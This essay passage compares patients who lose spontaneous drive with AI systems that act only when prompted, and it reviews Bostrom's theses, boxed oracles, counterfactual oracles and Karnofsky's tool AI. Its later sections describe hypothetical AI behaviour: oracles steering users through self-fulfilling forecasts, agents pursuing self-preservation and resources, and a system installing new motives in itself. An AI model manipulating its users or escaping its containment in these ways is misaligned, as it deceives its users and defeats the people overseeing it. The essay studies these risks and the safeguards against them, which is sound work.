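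The order of the questions mattered much more. On the longest exams, later questions got less effort, with a correlation of −0.48 between a question's position and the effort it received. Five of the models made a serious attempt at only about 40 percent of the questions on these exams. When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the valuable questions.

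These models were given the payoffs and mostly failed to use them. That is a problem for the idea that a questioner can simply state the stakes. But it doesn't show that a system has to care about the world to allocate its thinking well, because a model that strongly wanted the points could fail in the same way if it budgeted poorly. Five of the seven models were also small by 2026 standards.

A system can still do harm when the benefit it works towards is someone else's, however. The rule for valuing computations applies to any step that has benefits and drawbacks. If the system can only do further calculations, it will think for longer. If it can also rent more computers or persuade people to collect data, the same rule may favour doing so to answer the questioner. Smigrodzki's argument that a machine without drive would be safe is therefore weaker than his argument that a machine could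 lack drive.

### Habits from before the injury

Yudkowsky next argued that if the patients think normally when prodded, then deliberate desires must play little or no part in how most people think, and people must think "all on instinct". He himself worked deliberately at becoming more "Bayesian", which means revising beliefs as the rules of probability require. If he developed the condition, he wrote, he might lose that ambition and every skill he had to apply on purpose. Yet he might seem only slightly less intelligent, about as clever as he had been in 2004, because whatever he had learned more than a year earlier would have become automatic.

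On this view, a bedside examination measures abilities that drive helped to build years before. The professor fits this quite well, since his old knowledge could help him teach but was little use on the card test. He may have failed that test for other reasons, though. A better test would check whether patients can learn something new when someone prompts them throughout. If they can, a person may need drive to begin studying but not to learn.

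This objection suggests that a mind may need drive to become capable, though it leaves open whether an already capable mind needs it. The suggestion gives some support to the training reading, because if systems that want to learn also learn best, training might produce systems with wants. But a machine can get its practice in a way that a person can't, because its trainers can do the selecting. Yudkowsky had to work at thinking more efficiently, whereas the models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained came to do so without having to want to.

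### Brain damage as evidence about machines

Yudkowsky also asked why it should be wiser to generalise to AI from brain-damaged people than from healthy ones, when even the latter was unwise. This is a strong objection to Smigrodzki's forecast, which assumed that an injured brain resembles a machine nobody had built. But it doesn't support any of the three readings of "must", and it doesn't defend the conceptual reading against counterexamples, which need not resemble a computer.

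He thought the patients were possible because natural selection had assembled the human mind from a "grab-bag of ad-hoc mechanisms", so an injury could disable the goal system for eating and spare the one for thinking. In "any decently designed AI", he wrote, the two would be the same mechanism. He therefore conceded that the two can be separate in humans, and his claim about AI depends on how well the AI is designed. Engineers who train a neural network do not choose its internal mechanisms one by one, so a trained system may be as much of a grab-bag as a brain.

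His explanation also fits the patients poorly, because their thinking was affected along with their appetite. The police officer ate when somebody served him a meal and thought when somebody asked him a question, but he did neither unprompted. Habib compares the loops for motivation, movement and thought to three gears turning together, with the motivational part of the striatum driving the other two. When that part fails, the loops for movement and thought no longer run unprompted. If Habib is right, human brains already have something like the shared mechanism that Yudkowsky expected only in a well-designed machine, and people can keep their abilities when it breaks.

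### Falling behind, or losing the condition

In his last objection, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with "an architecture capable of athymhormia" would be at such a cognitive disadvantage that it would drop out of the "race to Singularity", meaning the race to build AI far more intelligent than people. If such an AI somehow prospered, he thought the condition would "wash out of its architecture".

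Yudkowsky's prediction that these systems will lose the race fits the selection reading. He thought systems without drive would think less well, a claim that depends on his earlier point about utilities. This disadvantage should shrink if trainers can give a system good habits of allocating thought, or if questioners can tell it what is at stake. Carlsmith and Tarsney later argued that people would find agents more useful, a competitive reason for building them that does not depend on how well they think.

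The idea that the condition would disappear is closer to the training reading, because the system would begin without drive and acquire it as it improved. Yudkowsky did not explain whether developers or the system itself would make this change.

The phrase "capable of" makes the forecast bolder than it first appears, because the forecast then covers any design whose drive could fail while its ability survived, even if its drive is currently working.

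### Whether investigation needs curiosity

Five months later, Richard Loosemore (2005) posted *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* to another mailing list, SL4. He argued that an AI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence to determine what it felt compelled to do. The default motive would be curiosity. Without it, he wrote, the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles". He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons for thinking this division between motivation and intelligence necessary, but that his argument had taken it as given.

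The patients only partly confirm Loosemore's image of the infant, because a question can rouse them, whereas nobody asks the infant anything. His claim is about starting to act without being prompted, so it is compatible with Smigrodzki's forecast of a machine that is useful when people prompt it.

The more serious difficulty for Smigrodzki is that an engineer who gave an epistemic engine just enough drive to investigate might end up with a machine that had many other drives. Loosemore went on to imagine an AI that inspects its own blueprint and finds that curiosity is its only motive. It would wonder what other motives were like, and it could install them.

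Another list member, Brian Atkins, had objected that an AI would not override its goal, because doing so "isn't what it wants". Loosemore replied that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress and would gladly switch off the "anger module" responsible. He said this wish came from self-knowledge, not from any further motive. The example is unconvincing, since a father who regrets shouting at his son presumably already cares about him. Loosemore also seems to have moved away from the idea that an AI's first motives probably would not determine its later ones. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), he argued that an AI that began with empathy for people would preserve it even when redesigning itself.

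Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2000 that an AI could seek knowledge without a separate drive to do so. A member of an earlier list had written that a superintelligence without curiosity seemed impossible to engineer, because people would have to force-feed it all its knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that it would seek knowledge to grant human wishes better, and that it would need goals and an ability to model reality, but not pleasure. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about what keeps an AI working on a problem, Smigrodzki (2002) asked whether the feedback involved might produce something like a feeling of intellectual unease. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would control the feedback, not the other way round.

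Nate Soares, who later led the institute where Yudkowsky worked, developed the point in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to make them explore, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until one can explain it. An AI that learns a great deal about the world probably needs the behaviours, but he sees no reason for it to need the pleasure or the human drive. In the gamble, for example, a system that buys the test because 3 is more than 1 has investigated something without having to enjoy finding out.

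Soares's argument counts against Loosemore's claim but does little to support Smigrodzki's prediction. In a footnote, Soares says he expects useful general AI to do something like pursuing goals, because it is hard to achieve a goal without in some sense trying to. The system he describes may have goals even if it lacks human feelings, whereas Smigrodzki predicted one that would answer well without wanting anything.

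Two readers of the essay disagreed about what training would produce. One expected powerful AI to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives add to the reward signals that a system learns from. The other expected curiosity to appear only where it was useful. For example, a fleet of robots that pooled their experience could explore well as a group even if each robot followed a single theory until the robot succeeded or was destroyed. Experiments on trained systems could settle this disagreement, but evidence from patients could not.

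### The two predictions

In Smigrodzki's prediction, the first useful general AI can reasonably mean the first that does many kinds of work well enough for people to rely on it. He was right if that system works well when asked, starts almost nothing without a cue and has no aims beyond the request, and wrong if it regularly begins projects that nobody asked for. A system that works for hours after one instruction would be harder to judge. It would still need someone to start it and give it an aim, but the patients tend to stop when the encouragement stops, so "mildly" would have to be read broadly. His claim that such an AI would be unlikely to turn on its owners needs separate evidence, because a system with no projects of its own could still do harm while carrying out someone else's.

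Yudkowsky expected AI in which ability and drive can separate to fall behind, or to lose that feature as it advanced. His prediction would gain support if the most capable systems increasingly acted without cues, and if developers who tried to remove this self-direction made their systems worse at solving problems. Systems that did nothing between cues would count against it if they remained among the most capable for years while improving greatly. He gave no date and allowed that an AI with the condition might prosper for a while, so the early success of such a system would not refute him.

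Even if AI systems do become more self-directed, his explanation could still be wrong. Developers might add initiative because customers will pay for it, and systems without it might reason just as well. To test his explanation, researchers would need to compare similarly trained systems that differ in self-direction and see whether the less self-directed ones solve fewer of the problems people give them.

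The two forecasts are compatible, because the first useful general AI could lack drive and its successors could acquire it.

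## 2008 to 2019: experiments on what the patients have lost and kept

Smigrodzki and Yudkowsky argued from descriptions of how the patients behaved, which don't establish why the patients do so little. They may have stopped valuing anything, or they may still value things but feel no push to pursue them. A patient who reasoned well would count against Yudkowsky's claim that thinking needs utilities, but only if that patient valued nothing. From 2008, researchers ran experiments that help distinguish these possibilities.

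### Squeezing a grip for money

Schmidt, D'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, asked 13 people with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip. All 13 had damage to the striatum and the globus pallidus on both sides. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In another, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when people are excited and sweat slightly. The study compared these patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's disease deprives the striatum of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, and often makes people apathetic.

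The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, the people with auto-activation deficit did not vary their force with the sum on offer.

Their performance under instruction shows that they were strong enough to squeeze hard and could vary their grip. Their skin responses suggest that the money still mattered to them. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. This fits Habib's account of the motivational loop and gives some support to his suggestion that patients may have feelings they don't show. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* (2019), in a discussion of dementia, similarly distinguishes people who no longer value a reward from people who cannot turn its value into action,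 and associates auto-activation deficit with the second problem.

The choice of comparison group makes the evidence for what the patients had lost stronger than the evidence for what they had kept. Schmidt's team compared them with people who had Parkinson's disease and were off their dopamine medication. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016) reports that people with Parkinson's make less effort for the same reward when they are off this medication than when they are on it. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* (2021) reports that those who are apathetic are less willing to make a physical effort, especially for a small reward. So the patients with auto-activation deficit failed at something that even people with weakened motivation could do. But their skin responses and control of force only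 matched those of a group that may itself fall short of normal. With 13 people in each group, the experimenters could also have missed a modest difference.

Another possible explanation is that the money task left the patients to decide how hard to squeeze, whereas the instructions told them. Patients who have trouble choosing among many possible responses might then fail the money task for reasons unrelated to motivation. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) provides some evidence against this. Its healthy volunteers squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report how much money was at stake, so people do not seem to need to make a deliberate choice for money to affect their grip. Telling patients to squeeze harder for larger sums would still be a useful test. If they could do it, that would show they can use the amounts to guide their movements once someone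 gives them the rule.

The grip test may also not be specific to this syndrome. Cléry-Melin, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, used a similar method to test whether incentives fail to motivate people with major depression, who, unlike these patients, feel sad.

If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the patients still have something that could serve as utilities, at least for money, so they are poor counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim about utilities. They would also be a less reassuring model for a safe machine than Smigrodzki supposed, because a mind that evaluates outcomes without acting on its evaluations would need only one more connection to start acting on them.

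### Restoring the response to reward with a drug

In at least one man, medication seems to have repaired that connection. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. He had been exuberant and outgoing. After the strokes he lost his job and lacked the impetus to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but when he moved to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day sitting at home until his flatmates came back and cooked. His IQ was in the normal range and he was not depressed. He seems to have been less inert than the professor. He knew he had changed, but it did not seem to worry him much.

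Adam and colleagues tested KD with a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green. He had to move his eyes to a target when the light turned green. The amber light lasted about three-quarters of a second, but the exact time varied. An eye movement at the instant of green paid 150 pence, and one that came *t* milliseconds later paid 150 × e^(−*t*/100) pence. Moving too early cost 10 pence.

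An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to launch, so healthy volunteers who waited to see green typically moved about 280 milliseconds after it appeared, which earned them about 9 pence. When volunteers guessed instead, their well-timed guesses clustered around 63 milliseconds after green and earned about 80 pence each. About half of their guesses came before green and cost them 10 pence each. Guessing therefore earned roughly 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35 pence on average, nearly four times as much as waiting.

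The volunteers moved early more often as they gained experience, from 31 percent of the first hundred trials to 45 percent of the third hundred. KD moved early in 8 percent of the first hundred trials and 7 percent of the last hundred.

In another task, a target appeared on the left or right, and quick eye movements to only one side earned money. The rewarded side changed every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people were slightly faster towards the rewarded side, but KD was not. Adam's group then treated him with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. After four weeks without treatment, they started him on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

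| | Time to start moving the eyes: paying side, other side | Early movements in the traffic-light game | Winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 ms, 219 ms | 42% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms, 236 ms | 8% | 14p |
| KD after months on levodopa | 206 ms, 242 ms | 33% | 23p |
| KD after four weeks without medication | No significant difference | About as few as before treatment | 14p |
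| KD on ropinirole | 183 ms, 208 ms | 45% | 27p |

On ropinirole he also talked more spontaneously outside the laboratory, took more interest in what was going on around him, and found a job. His score on a 12-point scale of lost initiative and interest fell from 8 to 4, the top of the normal range.

KD is one patient, and the researchers did not give him a placebo as they did some of the healthy volunteers. Practice probably made him faster in general, but it does not explain why his movements towards the unrewarded side became slightly slower on levodopa, or why the difference between the two sides disappeared when he stopped taking it. Adam and colleagues considered whether he had been afraid of the 10-pence fine. That could explain his results in the traffic-light game but not in the other task, which had no fines. They did not measure his skin responses, so we can't tell from his results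 alone whether he had stopped valuing the money or had valued it without acting on it.

The treatment may work only for some injuries. LD, the young man with the heroin overdose, took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day, and his doctors saw no change. Two other drugs, one of them an antidepressant, did not help him either. KD's striatum was intact and had a good supply of dopamine, so Adam and colleagues suggest the drugs may have acted there. LD's striatum was extensively damaged, which may be why levodopa failed.

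KD's case supports Smigrodzki's view that drive has its own mechanism. KD's IQ was normal while his initiative was low, and the drug ropinirole raised his initiative. The traffic-light game also supports Yudkowsky's expectation that a mind without drive will do worse at the problems people give it. KD had been told to make as much money as possible, and the lights cued him on every trial, yet he won only about half as much before treatment as he did on ropinirole. But the game rewarded speed and a willingness to take risks more than reasoning, so it doesn't show that his reasoning improved.

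The game also bears on Yudkowsky's suggestion that a bedside examination mostly measures abilities that drive helped to build years earlier. KD showed no sign of learning a new and profitable strategy in 500 trials. An hour after his first dose of levodopa, his early movements rose from 14 percent to 43 percent within a single session. This may not mean that he needed drive to learn, because he largely abandoned the strategy when he stopped the medication, and Adam and colleagues point out that a lasting effect on learning should have survived the break. He may have known that early movements paid but found them too much trouble.

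### Dreams in people with blank minds

*Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) examined patients' sleep to learn more about the blank minds that some of them report. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the brainstem is thought to stimulate the cortex. If these patients can think but cannot start thinking on their own, this stimulation might trigger their thoughts.

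The researchers monitored 13 patients and 13 healthy people for two nights and asked them all to keep a dream diary at home. According to Live Science, the patients left their diary pages blank day after day. The blank pages are hard to interpret, since a person who starts almost nothing might dream and not write it down. So the researchers woke people and asked them about their dreams.

When woken from REM sleep, 4 of the 13 patients (31 percent) reported that something had been going through their minds, compared with 12 of the 13 healthy people (92 percent). The patients' dreams were short and plain, with nothing bizarre or emotional. Some were about shaving or talking to relatives. Leu-Semenescu and colleagues concluded that the brainstem can set off simple images, but that a full dream with a plot and feelings needs parts of the cortex to interpret those images.

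Most of these patients did not have entirely blank minds during the day, contrary to the impression given by press reports. Of the thirteen, six reported a complete blank, one a partial blank, and six none. Two of the seven patients with a daytime blank reported a dream, as did two of the six without one. These numbers are tiny, but they provide no evidence that people with blank minds by day are less likely to dream.

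The two patients who reported dreams but no daytime thoughts are the most informative people in the study. They described their dreams when woken, so they were evidently able and willing to report thoughts when they had some. This makes their daytime reports more credible, because it suggests they didn't say "nothing" only because it was the easiest answer.

Their dreams also show that some mental activity can begin without an external cue. The image of shaving came before the researcher's question, and nobody had suggested it. If the brainstem theory is right, the brainstem supplied the cue that another person supplies during the day. Smigrodzki's forecast of a machine that starts almost nothing without a cue therefore depends on the machine having no internal source of cues, and a computer can easily have one, such as a timer.

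The other nine patients reported no dreams from REM sleep, and the study cannot show whether they had none or forgot them. Daytime blanks raise the same question. Andrillon's review of research on "mind blanking" in healthy people, *Where is my mind*, defines it to include both having no thoughts and not remembering thoughts that have just passed. The Paris Brain Institute says that blanks seem to be very common after long mental effort or a lack of sleep, and leaves open whether they are an illusion caused by faulty memory. Faulty memory is a more plausible explanation for LD, who also said that his mind was completely empty, than for the professor.

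### Cued and uncued thinking in one patient

Riveros and colleagues tested LD's memory with a standard test in which a person learns 16 words and tries to recall them in three rounds, for a maximum score of 48. After each attempt, the examiner gives a cue for every missing word, such as its category. Healthy people recall about 39 without help and 46 once the cues are included. Fifteen months after his injury, LD recalled 15 without help and 40 once the cues were included, so with cues he recalled 25 of the 33 he had missed. After a delay, he recalled only 5 of the 16 words on his own, but 14 with cues.

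LD had therefore stored most of the words but could not recall them without cues. Answering "What were you thinking about?" also requires recall without cues. If he needs a hint to recall a word he has just learned, he may also need one to recall a thought, so his report of an empty mind is weak evidence that he had no thoughts. He probably had trouble storing words as well, because his total with cues was still below normal and his scans showed some shrinkage of both hippocampi, which are important for memory.

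His results on the California card sorting test were similar. In the first part, the person sorts cards by as many different rules as they can think of. The examiner then sorts the cards and the person names the rule. In the last part, the person sorts the cards using increasingly explicit hints from the examiner. LD took the test at 15 months and again at 36 months, by which time his drive had largely recovered.

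| Task | Normal score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled once cues are included | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct sorts without cues | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct sorts with explicit cues | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Rules named after the examiner sorts | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Words produced from a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Visual reasoning (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |

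LD still needed cues to recall many words after he had regained most of his drive. At 36 months he recalled slightly fewer words without cues than he had at 15 months, and cues brought back 27 of the 35 he missed. If he had failed at 15 months only because he did not bother to search his memory, he should have done better once his drive returned.

The card test results are less clear. With explicit cues, he sorted well on both occasions. Without them, he improved from 8 correct sorts, far below normal, to 12, somewhat below normal, and he repeated himself less. He could also produce three times as many words beginning with a given letter. Riveros and colleagues describe these gains as slight. But both tasks require a person to keep producing new responses, and more drive should help with that, so some of his trouble with thinking at 15 months may have come from loss of drive. Practice could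 also account for part of the gain.

LD hardly improved at naming the rules when the examiner sorted the cards into two groups and he only had to say how they differed. He named 2 or 3 rules, while healthy people name about 14. This result complicates the idea that he could think well as long as he had a cue. He could sort the cards correctly when told the rule, but seeing them already sorted did little to help him find it.

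Poor reasoning in general is an unlikely explanation, because LD scored average on Raven's matrices, in which people work out which piece completes a pattern. That test offers several answers to choose from, whereas the card test requires people to come up with the answer themselves. LD's results therefore support the idea that patients such as the professor fail at finding rules because they cannot come up with possibilities, even if they can judge them well. But naming a rule also requires language, and LD's verbal IQ was only 79 at 15 months and 84 at 36 months.

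The memory test also helps answer whether someone without drive can learn anything new, which KD's game left open. At 15 months LD had marked loss of drive, but he still learned a list of words and, with cues, recalled 14 of the 16 after a delay. People who have lost much of their drive can evidently learn simple material if another person organises the learning. This weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that the patients rely on what they learned before the injury, though learning a list of words is very different from learning a new skill.

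### One deficit or two

LD regained much of his drive but still had difficulty organising his own thinking. The travelling salesman with strokes in both thalami shows roughly the opposite pattern, though his recovery was less complete than Habib suggests. Engelborghs (2000), in *Loss of psychic self-activation after paramedian bithalamic infarction*, followed him for 18 months and found that his apathy, indifference and memory decline persisted, while his other early symptoms disappeared. Because his reasoning recovered but his memory did not, he isn't an example of a person whose thinking returned to normal without his drive.

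Even with this correction, the two patients together are better evidence than either alone, because they rule out the possibility that one ability is simply quicker to recover than the other. LD's case alone could mean that drive recovers more quickly than organised thinking, but the salesman recovered his reasoning and not his drive. LD's case in turn rules out the reverse explanation, which the salesman's alone would allow.

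Riveros and colleagues explain LD's recovery by the location of his injuries. The damage was worst in the upper part of his striatum, which belongs to circuits for planning and reasoning, and spared most of the lower part, which belongs to the motivational loop. If the lower part had only been stunned, drive could return as it recovered, while the dead tissue above left his thinking impaired. But LD had been without oxygen, which injures the brain widely, and he also had reduced blood flow in the front of the cortex and some damage to the white matter there. Injury low in the pallidum also doesn't always have the same effect. Riveros and colleagues cite a patient with such an injury after a methadone overdose who developed what looked like severe depression, with hopelessness and guilt, while planning and reasoning remained intact.

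*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2017) also distinguishes a cognitive form of apathy from a loss of auto-activation, which it describes as a weakened link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it.

Cue-dependent action and cue-dependent thought may be one deficit or two, depending on what the cue does for thought. A cue can start a train of thought in someone whose mind was idle, or help someone who is already thinking to find a word, a rule or a next step. The need for cues to start thinking seems to go with the need for cues to start acting. As LD became more active, he reported more mental activity and said he was dreaming again, while the salesman remained inert and reported that his mind was still empty. These are self-reports, and LD's were not always reliable. At three years he said he no longer had compulsions,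 but his score on a scale that measured them had not changed.

However, starting to think and starting to act are not quite the same ability. Six of the 13 patients in the dream study had lost much of their self-driven behaviour without reporting a blank mind. They may have had a milder form of a single disorder, or the damage may have spared whatever starts a thought. Showing that the two abilities are fully separable would also require patients with an active life and an empty mind, and these studies had none.

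Needing help to organise thought is a different deficit from having trouble starting. At three years, LD had regained much of his ability to start but still had trouble choosing subgoals, which is another of the four parts of acting on one's own. A questioner would help him a great deal by supplying the steps, but only a little by saying "go on".

Smigrodzki wrote that prodding brings out the patients' intelligence, but he did not distinguish between these two kinds of help. His forecast depends on patients who think well when they are asked a question and then left alone to answer it. The salesman, whose reasoning recovered, is closer to this than LD is, but he stopped whatever he was doing when the encouragement stopped. The experiments support Smigrodzki's premise that drive can fail while reasoning survives, but they don't show a patient reasoning alone through a long problem after a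 single prompt.

They also bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a mind needs utilities to decide what to think about. Three years on, LD wanted to see films and go shopping, but he still needed a hint to recall most of the words he had learned. Preferences may be necessary for directing one's own thinking, but in his case they were not enough.

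## 2012 to 2019: AI designed only to answer, and the claim that agents would replace it

Smigrodzki's forecast depended on the idea that a machine could have ability without drive. Seven years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might, for example, value only calculating the decimals of pi.

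The thesis doesn't quite cover the patients. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent with both. A mind with no goal has no place on this graph. Even when he imagines a system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires, he supposes its designers could make it pursue a final goal. He neither asserts nor denies that a mind could be intelligent and want nothing.

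Bostrom's definition of intelligence allows for such a mind. He defines it as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, and a person can have a skill without using it or can use it for somebody else's purposes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom grants that this man could reason impeccably. If the indifference spread to Wednesdays and then to the rest of the week, it would be hard to name the day on which he stopped being intelligent, although by the end he would have nothing of his own to plan for.

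It is less clear that the patients have reached that point. Bostrom notes that an agent may not "have" a motivation unless it is connected to how the agent makes decisions. In the grip experiment, money changed the patients' skin responses but not how hard they gripped, so they may have had a goal that no longer affected their actions. The professor ate on principle, so something still moved him to eat.

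Another of Bostrom's claims, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why it matters for safety whether a goal works. It holds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, thinking better and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it really had 32. All these reasons come from the final goal, so a mind without a working goal would lack them. The young woman who stayed in the sun until it burned her, and the police officer who did not ask for food after a day without eating, neglected even their own preservation. Their cases are the best support for Smigrodzki's view that a machine like them would be unlikely to turn on its owners, at least while nobody had given it a task.

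### Oracles and self-fulfilling forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle as a potentially dangerous agent whose designers allow it no actions except answering questions. Armstrong had examined the idea earlier with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). People isolate the computer from the world, ask it a question and read the answer. They can allow only a short list of possible answers, which leaves less room for a manipulative message. They can also score each answer separately, so that the system gains nothing by influencing what people ask next. Some answers are easy to check. If an oracle finds two numbers that multiply to give a very large one, anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

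Isolating an oracle does not stop people from acting on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through those answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* traces this motive to the scoring, since an oracle judged on accuracy can do better by making the world more predictable.

*Predicting perverse donors* has a simple example. The owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks a very capable AI to forecast next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero, as forecast.

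An invented example shows why a system might give that answer. Suppose that without an alarming forecast the profit would average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000. The oracle's penalty is the square of its error in thousands of dollars.

| Forecast | Owner's response | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Carries on as usual | 40² = 1,600 |
| $0 | Always closes the company | 0 |
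| $0 | Closes it 9 times in 10 | 0.1 × (100² + 40²) = 1,160 |
| $0 | Closes it half the time | 0.5 × (100² + 40²) = 5,800 |

With these numbers, a forecast of zero has the smaller expected penalty once the owner is more than about 86 percent likely to believe it and give up. The incentive to forecast zero therefore grows with the oracle's reputation. It arises because a closed company is easier to predict than an open one, and doesn't require the system to dislike the company.

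Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Suppose a machine erases one answer in ten at random before anyone sees it, and the trainers score only the erased answers. The owner cannot react to an erased forecast, so the profit averages $100,000, and that is the best forecast. A forecast of zero would now receive an average penalty of 11,600. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms with a diagram of causes and effects that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

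But the owner wants to know what will happen in the world where people do read the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection and gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10 percent or 90 percent would come true if the oracle announced it. A forecast of 80 percent would too, but only precariously. The oracle has to choose among these numbers on grounds that her question did not supply, and its choice affects her company's chances.

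Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, calculated by a rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the chance of success if the oracle gave no information, and the other is the figure that repeated forecasting would settle on. Suppose the chance with no information were 50 percent. Announcing 50 percent would lower it, announcing the lower figure would lower it again, and the forecasts would eventually settle at 10 percent. The oracle would then answer "between 10 and 50 percent". That range leaves out 90 percent, which would also have come true if announced, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast.

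ANG, the woman with dynamic aphasia, also got stuck on questions with several acceptable answers. An oracle scored on accuracy would not, because its score would favour one answer over the others.

Such an oracle has a standing aim, accuracy, that does not come from the person asking the question. The patients seem to have no equivalent. The professor answered accurately, but he showed no interest in steering the conversation and would have gained nothing by making his neurologist easier to predict. The oracle's designers confine it because they assume it might do a great deal if let out. Nobody had to confine the professor, who was free to leave his chair but mostly stayed in it. The oracle is therefore a poor match for Smigrodzki's machine, even though both stay silent until somebody asks them something.

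But training a system on accuracy does not guarantee that it will pursue accuracy. It may only learn habits that scored well during training. This apparently happened with the small language models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained to reason briefly. A simple predictor with no detailed model of the world might never learn that a forecast of zero can cause a company to close.

Yet even a forecaster with no aim can do damage. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives slightly less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is nothing. Suppose the donor always gives £100,000 less than predicted, and a program predicts whatever the donor gave last time. It starts at £1,000,000, then predicts £900,000, then £800,000, and by the tenth round the donor gives nothing. If the donor instead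 gave £100,000 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the same program would push the gift up to that limit. In both cases, the final prediction doesn't depend on what the donor originally intended to give.

The program has no desires and would pass any test for lack of drive. The harm comes from the feedback loop between its predictions and the donor's response. So Smigrodzki's claim that a machine without drive would be safe holds only if people notice when its answers change what it is predicting.

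### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that it assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. He had the same complaint about *Thinking Inside the Box*, which he read as a paper about an agent trapped in a box. He thought Google Maps was a better model. It scores many possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take it or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone.

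Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would best maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He suspected, but was not highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before doing any of them. If so, a programmer could replace "execute" with "display" in any sufficiently transparent design.

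In the grip experiment, patients seemed to evaluate the money without acting on the evaluation, which gives this idea some neurological support. This is close to a program with its last step missing, so the patients resemble a tool more than an oracle whose goal is to be right. The comparison fails in one respect, because many of the patients stop partway through a task, whereas a tool asked for a route completes the calculation.

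| Part of acting on one's own | People with auto-activation deficit | Oracle that pursues accuracy | Karnofsky's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Rarely without a cue | Waits for a question | Waits for a request |
| Continuing | Many stop without encouragement | Works until it has an answer | Works until it has scored the options |
| Choosing subgoals | Varies between patients | Chooses steps in its reasoning | Suggests steps for people to take |
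| Having ends | Little sign of any | Accuracy | None beyond the quantity in the request |

Karnofsky also responded to Yudkowsky's claim, in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague, and replied that modern software carries out powerful searches without wanting anything. His reply works well for route planning, where programmers can write the search procedure themselves. It is less convincing for a problem nobody knows how to approach, because the system would have to decide how to search.

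Some of Karnofsky's critics thought the scoring step was dangerous because a tool might gather data to score its options better. He answered that the tool would work with the data it had. If more data would help, it could explain what it needed and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. They might skip some of these reviews once the tool had proved reliable.

A tool with no wants could still recommend something dangerous. The essay *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking one for the best plan that uses only the resources its controller already has. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan might be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting it, just as Google Maps recommends a motorway without wanting anyone to take it. But a person who followed the advice would end up with an agent, as would a programmer who changed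 the tool to execute its plans instead of displaying them.

### Whether agents would replace tools

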